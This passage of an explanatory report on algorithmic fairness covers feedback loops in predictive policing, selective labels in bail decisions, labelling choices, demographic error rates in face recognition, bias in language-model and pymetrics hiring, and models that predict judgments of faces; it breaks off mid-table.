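Arrest records raise a further problem if the police use predictions to decide where to patrol, because the patrols then produce the next batch of data. In 2016, Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* explored this with PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities were using. In PredPol, each recorded incident raises the predicted crime rate nearby for a while, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks.

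Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. They built a synthetic population of likely drug users from public health data to compare with the police records. According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*, the records contained 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac fed the crimes found by simulated officers back into the algorithm, its predictions moved further from the estimated drug use.

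This was a simulation, and The Markup (2021) points out that it did not involve PredPol's actual predictions. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing*, the company said in its defence that it did not predict drug crimes at all, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair objection to treating the Oakland maps as a record of what PredPol did. But by giving that reason, the company also conceded the main point, that some crime data reflect where the police choose to look. PredPol's other defence, that its algorithm used no data on race, is weaker, since a neighbourhood can stand in for race.

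Police records can become less accurate about where crime happens even when every entry is a real crime. In a small example, two districts have equal crime, but the police start with 60 recorded incidents in one and 40 in the other. Each day the patrol goes to the district with the higher count and records one more incident there. After 100 days the counts are 160 and 40, and the first district's share has risen from 60% to 80%.

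This result depends on three assumptions. The patrol always goes to the district with the higher count, however small the lead. Only patrols add to the record, so the other district's count stays at 40 whatever happens there. And nobody adjusts the counts for the number of visits.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, relax the first assumption. In their model, an officer chooses a district at random each day, with probabilities that match the districts' shares of recorded incidents. If two districts have equal crime but start with 60% and 40% of the recorded incidents, the first district's expected share stays at 60%. In any single run, its share drifts a little before settling, nearly always between 50% and 70%. The error doesn't grow on average, but nothing corrects it, so the police never learn that the districts have equal crime.

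Runaway feedback returns even when the districts differ only slightly. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to district A and an 11% chance on each visit to B. If patrols start out evenly split, 11 of every 21 new incidents, or 52.4%, come from B. B's share of the record rises, so it gets more patrols, which raise its share again. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets all the patrols, although a split in proportion to crime would give it 52.4%.

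Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can report crimes even where police don't patrol. In the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, estimated drug use implied that the busier one should get 56.7% of the patrols. When the simulation used only crimes that officers found, it eventually sent all the patrols to that district. When residents' reports counted for half, the share settled at about 60%, which is still too high, but much closer to the estimate. This suggests that the size of the problem depends heavily on the type of crime, since few people call the police about drug use, while victims usually report car theft.

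Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the data that goes into the prediction software, without changing the software itself. Before each round of training, the police would discard some of the incidents officers found in each district, and they would discard a larger share where officers visit more often. If 90% of patrols go to one district, they discard 90% of the incidents found there and only 10% of those found in the other. In the example with equal crime, the first district gets 60% of visits and keeps 40% of its incidents, while the second gets 40% of visits and keeps 60%. Both products are 0.24, so the two districts add new entries at the same rate and the record moves towards an even split. In 300 simulated runs of PredPol over a year, the uncorrected predictions varied wildly, while the corrected ones stayed around the right share but were still quite noisy.

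The correction can't help if the patrol always goes to the district with the higher count, because there are then no incidents from the other district to keep. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop more people per hour in one district, the correction accounts for the number of visits but not for the extra stops. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail without this assumption.

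### The outcomes that bail judges never see

Decisions affect how often a crime enters the record in predictive policing, but in a bail hearing they can determine whether there is a meaningful outcome to record. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the court never finds out whether the people in jail would have come back for their hearings. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for this problem.

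*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) stresses that selective labels are common wherever a decision screens people in or out. Employers see the work only of people they hired, and welfare agencies confirm fraud only in cases they investigate. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) gives an example from small loans. Repayment records can show whether a model was right to reject someone a loan officer had approved, but not whether it was right to approve someone the officer had rejected.

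A developer training a model on bail records must decide how to handle defendants who were kept in jail. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, compared five ways of doing this, using 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. About 3.8% of all defendants failed to appear in court. The rate was 0.01% among those denied bail, because people rarely escape from jail. The researchers treated most defendants who could not pay bail the same way as those denied it, because they too usually stayed in custody.

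| What to do with defendants held in jail | What has to be true for this to work |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded label, which is nearly always "appeared" | They would have come to court if released |
| Label them all "failed to appear" | None of them would have come |
| Leave them out | They are like a random sample of all defendants |
| Leave them out, and count released people who resemble them more heavily | The records include everything that influenced release, and every kind of defendant had some chance of it |
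| Give them the outcomes of the most similar released people | The measure of similarity picks out people who would behave alike |

Keeping the recorded labels turns the defendants whom judges considered most dangerous into examples of people who reliably come to court. Labelling them all as failures instead treats every past decision to jail someone as correct and trains the model to reproduce those decisions. Steging and Zbiegień suggest using these two options as lower and upper limits, to see how far the predictions depend on the unknown outcomes.

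Across three types of model and five treatments of missing outcomes, the choice of treatment changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. The exception was extra weighting, which made almost no difference compared with leaving out the people whose outcomes were missing. The results don't show which treatment is best, because the outcomes needed to judge that don't exist. A defendant would also struggle to contest a guessed label, because they couldn't prove what would have happened.

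### Can a model beat the judges?

Missing outcomes also make it hard to compare a model with the judges who might use it. Kleinberg and colleagues made this comparison in a 2018 study of bail decisions, and their results are the strongest evidence in this area that prediction can improve on human decisions. They applied gradient-boosted trees to New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. This method builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

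Their comparison relies on two facts about courts. Cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 135 skip court or commit a crime. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 do. The researchers use the model to rank the lenient judge's 900 by risk, and pretend to jail the riskiest 100. If those 100 include 45 of the 135, 90 remain among the 800 people still released, which is fewer than the strict judge's 110 at the same release rate. Every outcome needed for this calculation is known, because the lenient judge released all 900 people.

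In one policy simulation, the model's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and the courts could have made these gains while also reducing racial disparities. Although the model was trained on selective labels, achieving even half of these gains in real decisions would be a large improvement.

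Courts may not see gains of this size, partly because judges know things that the records leave out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, give expressions of remorse and gang tattoos as examples. If judges use this information well, the people they jailed were riskier than released people with similar records, and a simulation that ignores this will underestimate the risk of releasing them. But judges also respond to irrelevant things such as their own fatigue, which gives the model an advantage. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when judges have hidden information, the data can only narrow some comparisons to a range. The lenient-judge method reduces this problem, but cannot show how a model would perform on people whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

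Judges may also care about more than the outcome the model predicts, such as avoiding violent crime in particular or limiting racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for both, which weakens this objection.

A harder problem is that a model only advises a judge, who can ignore it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of such advice in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of some 1,900 cases, the judge saw a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature, based on the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses age and criminal history. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 75% when the judge had, but the judge's error rate did not change.

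Randomisation makes the error rates comparable because the two sets of cases should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released on a signature. Nobody knows that number, but it cancels out when the two sets are compared. If the judge released 50 of these people in one set and 40 in the other, the judge must have required cash bail from about ten more of them in the second set.

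The score alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting who would miss a court date or commit a new violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have done neither. No court followed the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its performance. The uncertainty comes from cases where the judge required cash bail and the score recommended release. When the judge did not see the score, these made up 9.4% of cases, few enough for the range to be informative. A language model of the time also did worse than the judge.

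The trial tested a much simpler tool in one county, so it does not refute the New York study. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most risk tools in use are simple scores of this kind, and the only machine-learning system they could find in real use was at Pennsylvania's parole board. They report that six common pretrial tools have an AUC between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who goes on to fail than to a random person who doesn't, and a coin toss would get 0.5. They also find that evidence is mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, and that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. The New York result is good evidence that judges' decisions could be improved, but it is still unclear whether showing judges a prediction would achieve that improvement.

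### Asking whether something breaks a rule

Developers can avoid old records by paying people to label examples, but the labels then depend on what the developers ask. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of asking that seem equivalent. They invented four simple rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

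For the descriptive labels, one group of people saw the three features but not the rule, and said whether each feature was present in an item. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, counting a violation if a person had ticked any of the features. For the normative labels, another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then chose the features that justified their answer. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled each item in each way.

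People were consistently less willing to say that an item broke a rule than to say that it had a feature the rule forbade, which suggests that judging a violation involves more than spotting a feature and applying the rule. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Such a gap can easily change the result of a majority vote. If 12 of 20 people see too much sugar in a meal but only 9 say that it breaks the policy, the meal is labeled a violation when the label is based on the feature, but not when people judge the violation directly.

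Giving the descriptive group context, such as telling them that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the gap. In a separate check, the order of the questions made no significant difference. People judging violations also reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the descriptive group did. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. A wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, can punish a person who did nothing wrong. Their explanation fits the results, though the experiment did not test it.

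The harshness of the descriptive labels carried over to models trained on them. When the researchers tested these models against people's direct judgments, the models were less accurate than those trained on normative labels and wrongly found more violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. The wording of a question can therefore matter as much as the size of a dataset, though size usually gets far more attention.

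The experiment used invented rules and workers from one online platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so the gap may be larger or smaller among real moderators or officials. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely use descriptive labels for systems that judge people, but companies disclose too little about their labelling to confirm it. The researchers found some examples, including software that checks dress at construction sites and software that supervises online exams.

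Normative labels are the better choice only if the aim is to reproduce human judgment. Someone who thinks people are too lenient, or lenient towards the wrong people, may not want to reproduce their judgment. Factual labels don't guarantee fairness either, because re-arrest is a factual label but is still distorted.

### When the people labelling disagree

All this assumes that each item has one right label, but people often disagree about what it is. Among meals where at least 20% of the descriptive answers disagreed with the majority, the choice of question made a significant difference for as many as 63%, compared with 38% of all meals. People are also most likely to appeal in contested cases. The same issue affects any label that consists of people's opinions, including ratings of faces.

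Röttger and colleagues, who studied labels for hateful speech, distinguish two ways of handling disagreement among labelers. A developer can ask labelers for their own views and keep the variety, or give them detailed guidelines and try to get them to apply a single standard. Balagopalan and colleagues respond that under both approaches, labelers still judge whether a text is hateful, which is a question about its features, and not whether the writer broke a rule.

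Disagreement among labellers also cannot explain the result. If people only had different ideas of what counts as a short skirt, the same proportion should have seen one under either question, but the proportion fell when a verdict depended on the answer.

Most large datasets have only a few labels per item, and many developers reduce those to a single answer. If 11 of 20 people would call a comment a violation, a dataset with one label per comment will record it as a violation slightly more than half the time and as acceptable otherwise. The developer then can't tell it apart from a comment on which all 20 agree.

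## What errors have been measured in face recognition and hiring?

Face recognition avoids many of the label problems described above, because labeling two photographs as the same person doesn't require judging that person's character or conduct. If a face recognition system makes more mistakes about one group, bad labels are therefore an unlikely cause, and a coverage gap is a more likely one. Hiring is nearly the opposite, because a hiring model often learns what a good applicant is like from people an employer has already chosen.

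Researchers have measured errors in face recognition and hiring more thoroughly than they have explained them. Vendors rarely let outsiders see their training data, so most studies test a finished product and can only infer the cause of its errors.

### Gender Shades

The best-known early test is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018). It examined software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, which is a different task from identifying the person. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, sorted them by gender and skin tone, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

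The products were right for 88% to 94% of the faces overall. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru also checked two public face collections that researchers commonly used, and found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one and 86% of the other. A coverage gap is therefore a plausible cause of the errors, but Buolamwini and Gebru could not test this explanation because they could not see the companies' training data. The companies later changed their products, so these error rates describe the earlier versions.

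### One threshold, different error rates

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and gives any pair of photographs a similarity score. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives (matches between different people) but more false negatives (failures to match two photographs of the same person).

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition systems. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a system normally uses one similarity threshold for everyone, because it cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. If a model is worse at telling members of one group apart, photos of different people from that group will get higher similarity scores, and more of these pairs will pass the threshold.

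Searching a large database multiplies the problem. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is f, and the database holds N photographs, then

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

When software searches a database for a face, the chance of a false match is roughly the number of people in the database multiplied by the software's false match rate, as long as the result is small. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, gives the example of a casino that compares its visitors with 500 known cheats, using software with a false match rate of one in a million. Each visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false matches.

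NIST gives another example in which the rates differ by sex. A database has 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women, 1 in 10 million between two men, and zero between a woman and a man. A thousand searches for women who aren't in the database would therefore produce about 200 false positives, and a thousand searches for men who aren't in it would produce about 8, even though women make up only a fifth of the database.

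False positive rates in face recognition can differ greatly between demographic groups. In its test, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the database returned a false positive. At that threshold, one algorithm's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, roughly 40% of searches. Some of that difference comes from the database, which had more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women. Another algorithm's false positive rates were within three times its rate for East European women.

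Comparing photographs in pairs removes the effect of the database. Grother reports that a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

NIST blames such gaps on developers who neither train on diverse faces nor train their models to equalise false positive rates. Some evidence supports this. The gaps appear even in good portraits, so poor photography can't be the whole explanation. Grother also notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese faces, which would make sense if their developers trained on more of them. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* states more cautiously that under-representation in training data *can* cause the gaps. NIST tests the algorithms without examining their training data, so its explanation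 is a well-informed inference.

False negatives usually differ less between groups than false positives do, and they depend more on the photograph. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera at the wrong height can capture a tall person's face at a bad angle. Better photography might reduce false negatives more than better training data would.

### The British police database

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran a similar test for the government, which published the results in December 2025 as *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory tested the Cognitec algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database. Police search about 19 million custody photographs roughly 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

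The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and about 180,000 real custody photographs. The custody photographs included about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups, so unequal numbers of photographs in the database can't explain the results.

| Group | False positives at threshold 0.8 | Correct matches at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
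| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The false positive rate at the lower threshold was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a large difference that the combined figure for Black people does not show. At the higher threshold there were no false positives, but the system found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database, compared with nearly all of them when it used no threshold. However, a missed match is much less dangerous for an innocent person than a false one.

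The exact ratios are uncertain. If the searches were spread evenly among the volunteers, about 1,600 were for White people, and 0.04% of those is about one false positive. One more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly, although the laboratory found the gap between groups statistically significant. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, so if an algorithm's false positives increase with database size, a threshold that produced none in the test might still produce some in practice.

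Police had already tried a higher threshold. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully argued against it because it produced fewer potential suspects. According to a summary of the same story, the change cut the share of searches with potential matches from 56% to 14%, and police chiefs reversed it after a month. Some of the missing matches would have been false, so the loss to investigations was smaller than the drop in matches.

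The Home Office says that trained staff check every potential match and that it has bought a new algorithm, which can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. It planned to begin operational trials in early 2026. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using version 5.5 of the old algorithm when 5.9 was available, and that Cognitec says its later versions have much less bias. The laboratory measured the algorithm's errors but did not trace them to its training data.

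Results look better for live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* found no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds it considered for police use. Parliament's science office, POST, reports that only 10 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were false. Ten false alerts are too few to compare groups reliably, but these results suggest that large gaps are avoidable.

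### From a false match to an arrest

In many investigations, police use no similarity threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, every face returned belongs to the wrong person, and avoiding a wrongful arrest depends on the people who review the list.

Grother names two men whom American police wrongly arrested after face searches, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. Detroit police were looking for someone who had stolen watches from a shop, and a search using a frame of security video returned Williams's driving licence photograph. Police then showed a set of photographs, including this one, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft, and the contractor picked Williams. This did not independently confirm the match, because the software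 had already searched a huge database for someone who looked like the thief, and the contractor was likely to see a resemblance too.

These cases show how a false match can lead to an arrest, but not how often that happens or how much of the risk comes from training data. In Britain, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) said there was no evidence that the biased search tool had caused harm in any individual case, but attributed this more to luck than design.

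Human witnesses also make mistakes. Grother cites a 2018 comparison of people and algorithms, and concludes that algorithms are far better than people at recognising strangers, especially when the person is tired, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group. Grother also cites a 2015 experiment in which David White and colleagues tested people on the kind of candidate lists that face recognition software produces. Students made mistakes on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used such software every day did no better. Specialist face examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

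Going back to unaided witnesses would therefore probably not make identification more accurate. But White's results also make human review of every match a less reassuring safeguard, because the software selects the lookalikes that people find hardest to reject. Neither comparison shows whether accuracy differs more between groups for software or for people.

### Swapping names and dialects

Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them similar résumés under different names. In a 2004 American experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with names such as Emily and Greg got about 50% more replies than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. The same method works on a language model. If the résumés differ only in name and the model gives one set of names higher scores on average, the names caused the difference.

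In a study published in *Nature* in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested how dialect affects language models' predictions about people. They gave the models texts in African American English and in standard American English, some of which had the same meaning, and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The models matched the writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials, they convicted these writers 68.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for writers of standard American English.

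The models' associations were also more negative than any that psychologists had recorded in experiments on Americans' stereotypes of African Americans, going back to 1933. The comparison is not quite exact, because the psychologists asked people about a named racial group, while Hofmann and colleagues gave the models only text in a dialect. When they asked the models about African Americans directly, the answers were much more favourable. Post-training with human feedback seemed to improve what the models said about race without removing their negative associations with the dialect.

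Those models, which included GPT-2 and GPT-4, are now old, and the texts were social media posts, not job applications. Studies of résumés have had mixed results:

| Study | What the models did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, 2024 | Compared résumés with job descriptions | Favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in 11.1% |
| Jiafu An and colleagues, 2025 | Scored about 361,000 résumés with randomised names | Scored women higher and Black men lower |
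| Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025 | Chose whom to interview, given realistic details about the employer | Favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men |

The 85.1% figure is the share of tests in which the models significantly favoured White-associated names, not the size of the advantage. An and colleagues estimated that the biases they found would change an otherwise similar candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks found differences in interview rates of up to 12%. They also found that telling the models to avoid discrimination worked in simple tests but often failed once they added details about the employer.

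A bias in favor of Black candidates and women is hard to explain as a simple copy of old associations on the web. Post-training may have overcorrected for those associations. These experiments show that the name affects the result, but they can't show why, because they vary the résumé and not the training data. Because the results are mixed, a finding about one model or prompt may not apply to another.

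The best comparison with human hiring comes from Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by about 2 percentage points. This is similar to An and colleagues' estimate for language models, so the models might discriminate about as much as employers do. But the experiments used different jobs and measured different outcomes, and some of the companies may have used screening software.

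A human recruiter may not correct a biased model's recommendations. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues, 528 people chose between job candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. Participants showed little racial preference when they worked alone, but when the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time.

### Four million job applications

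The Stanford hiring study that attracted news coverage in June 2026 can show what happens to real applicants, which experiments with invented résumés can't. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from December 2018 to December 2022 on about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants went through pymetrics, a company that screens people with online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks.

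For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants whose gameplay resembled the staff's. On average it rejected 41.8% of applications, and the researchers think a person was unlikely to consider those further.

The researchers applied the test that American regulators use to identify possible discrimination. For each position, they compared each racial group with the group that had the highest recommendation rate, which was not always White applicants. A position had an "adverse impact" on a group if the group's rate was less than four-fifths of the highest rate and the gap was statistically significant. If the highest rate was 60%, for example, any rate below 48% would meet the first condition.

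| Group | Recommended across all positions | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% |

When all positions are combined, every group passes the test, since the lowest rate, for Black applicants, is 90% of the rate for White applicants. An earlier pymetrics analysis had reported this result. But combining positions can hide gaps in individual jobs. Suppose 60% of White and 40% of Black applicants are recommended for one job, the percentages are reversed for another, and each job attracts equal numbers from both groups. Both jobs fail the test, even though the overall rates are identical. American guidelines apply the test to each job separately, so the breakdown by position is more relevant.

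The affected positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications and 14.7% of Asian applicants'. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. *Stanford study reveals bias toward Black and Asian applicants in AI hiring* (Sunil, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, but in the paper that figure is the share of applications. The share of applicants is 30.7%.

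Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and the test left out positions where too few did, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applications. They also had no independent measure of how well applicants would do the job, so the results don't show that the models rejected better candidates or that any employer broke the law.

The training data are a plausible source of the gaps. If an employer's current staff come mostly from one group, and groups differ in how they play the games, a model could learn to favor that group without any information about race. But the researchers could not see how pymetrics developed its models, and the gaps may have other causes. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, lists the choice of inputs, the ranking goal, the system's settings and how employers use its output as further sources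 of disparities in hiring.

Pymetrics tried to remove such disparities before releasing its models, and a study it funded found that the seven models inspected were trained with limits on adverse impact. Perhaps the people used to check for disparities differed from the people who later applied. That would be a different coverage gap from the lack of diversity in an employer's workforce, and including more varied staff in the training data might not fix it.

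### When one model screens for many employers

Recruiters can be biased too, but someone whom a prejudiced recruiter rejects can apply elsewhere and hope for a different recruiter. If the next employer uses the same model, the applicant will get the same score. Forty-two pymetrics models served more than one employer, although few applicants were scored by the same model at two employers. A more common problem was that different models gave similar answers, partly because pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days.

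About 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten got no recommendations. As a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, only 3% of people would be rejected by all four and fewer than 0.02% by all ten. Bommasani and colleagues did this calculation more carefully, using the positions' actual rejection rates, and still found more people with no recommendations than independent decisions would produce.

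Bommasani and colleagues then made the same calculation for Kline and colleagues' experiment and found that the number of applicants ignored by every employer was close to what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess in their own data may be a distinctive effect of relying on one vendor. But Kline's invented applicants were meant to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about who was weak. Real applicants differ in ability, and separate recruiters would probably agree about some of them too. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding.

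The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But in a simulation where people applied to a wider range of plausible jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendations below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### The claims against Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, alleging that the software discriminated on grounds including race, age and disability. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider his applications. Workday denies discriminating.

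In 2024 the court allowed the case against Workday to proceed on the theory that the company could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claims. In June 2026, according to Sunil, a federal judge ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and a federal ban on disability discrimination.

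These rulings decide only which claims can go forward, and none found that Workday's software discriminated. A hundred rejections could come from a biased model, strict requirements, strong competition or employers' own decisions. Telling these causes apart would require evidence like that the Stanford researchers had for pymetrics, including the software's recommendation for each application and the results for other applicants for the same jobs.

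## What does a model learn when it predicts judgments of faces?

Some companies sell software that is supposed to judge people by their appearance. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024), Andrews, Smart and Birhane describe products marketed as predicting how well job candidates will perform, and one for defence contractors marketed as detecting "terrorism" and "bingo playing". They class these products as physiognomy, the centuries-old practice of reading character from outward appearance.

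Claims about software that analyzes faces often confuse trait impressions, traits and outcomes. A trait impression is what observers infer about a person from appearance, such as that the person is trustworthy. A trait is what the person is actually like. An outcome is something that happens to the person later, such as getting a well-paid job. A model can predict impressions very accurately even if it contains almost no information about traits, and it can predict outcomes without measuring traits if employers or voters act on their impressions.

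A model's training labels show what it was fitted to predict. Strangers' ratings of a photograph record impressions, a personality questionnaire comes closer to recording traits, and job histories record outcomes. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026), which presents a model that infers personality from faces, warns that the model's predictions reflect impressions, not intrinsic personality, and advises against using them for high-stakes decisions.

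### A million first impressions

Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) built one of the largest datasets of impressions of faces for *Deep models of superficial face judgments*. They used StyleGAN2, a generative network trained on 70,000 photographs, to produce realistic faces of people who don't exist. They chose 1,004 faces without obvious flaws and recruited 4,157 people online to rate them on 34 attributes. These included fairly objective attributes, such as age and hair colour, and less objective ones, such as "trustworthy", "smart" and "believes in god". Each participant used a slider to rate 100 faces on a single attribute. Each face was rated by at least 30 people on each attribute, for a total of 1.02 million ratings.

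StyleGAN2 represents each face as a list of 512 numbers. The researchers predicted a face's average rating by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results:

predicted rating = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

The z values describe the face, and the w values are weights that the researchers fitted separately for each attribute. They used linear regression with a penalty that discourages very large weights. All the deep learning happened earlier, when the network learned to generate faces.

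On faces held back from the fitting, R² was between 0.5 and 0.8 for most attributes. It was lower for "typical", "familiar" and "gay".

No model could reach an R² of 1 here, because people disagree about faces and an average of 30 ratings still contains some chance variation. To estimate the ceiling, Peterson and colleagues randomly split the ratings of each face into two halves, averaged each half, and squared the correlation between the two sets of averages. If the halves correlate at 0.9, for example, the ceiling is 0.81, and a model with an R² of 0.75 is close to it. The true ceiling is probably a little higher, because an average of half the ratings is noisier than an average of all of them.

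The ceiling explains some of the weak results. The model for "familiar" had a low R² but came close to its ceiling, presumably because a face's familiarity depends mostly on whom the rater knows. The model for "Black", however, fell further short of its ceiling than most others, so it missed some of the agreement among people about which faces looked Black.

Peterson and colleagues suspect a coverage gap, because StyleGAN2 produced too few Black faces. They also considered the raters, of whom about 71% identified as White and 11% as Black. But the shortfall was smaller for some groups with even fewer raters, so they think the choice of faces mattered more, though they draw no firm conclusion. Whatever the reason, the models predict how a mostly White group of North Americans would see a face on average, and another population might see it differently.

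The researchers also used the models to alter faces. Adding a multiple of the weights for "trustworthy" to a face's 512 numbers produces a similar face that should look more trustworthy. They tested this for ten attributes in 20 experiments with about 1,000 new participants, using artificial faces and photographs of real people. Ratings rose with the strength of the change in every experiment except the one on making real faces look more familiar.

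This is more convincing evidence than a correlation would be that the models have found cues that affect impressions, but it doesn't show that the impressions are right. When the researchers made faces look smarter, the faces sometimes gained glasses, which make people look more intelligent without making them so. Peterson and colleagues stress that their ratings measure shared stereotypes and need not match what anyone is like.

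### Models that predict the wrong judgment

A model that predicts an impression well may not have learned that particular impression. Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, fitted a separate model for each of 14 judgments, including "trustworthy", "dominant", "feminine" and "threatening". They used ratings of 183 studio portraits of White people with neutral expressions, and left out the collection's 414 portraits of people who weren't White because they weren't studying the effects of race.

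They compared three ways of turning a face into numbers. The first used a network that other developers had trained to recognise people, the second used a network trained to recognise objects, and the third used simple facial measurements, such as the width of the nose and the size of the eyes. As in Peterson and colleagues' study, a linear regression then predicted the ratings from these numbers.

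Many studies test a model only on faces from the collection it was fitted to. Keles and colleagues also tested on five outside collections, each with its own raters: three sets of studio portraits (60, 66 and 40 faces), 300 computer-generated faces, and 504 Facebook photographs of 42 people. Four of the five had ratings for the same judgments as the training data, or for close synonyms or opposites. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings across those four. The average for facial measurements covers only three, because the researchers' software could not extract the measurements from the Facebook photographs.

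| Source of the numbers | Numbers per face | Average correlation with ratings | Fall in correlation after altering the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
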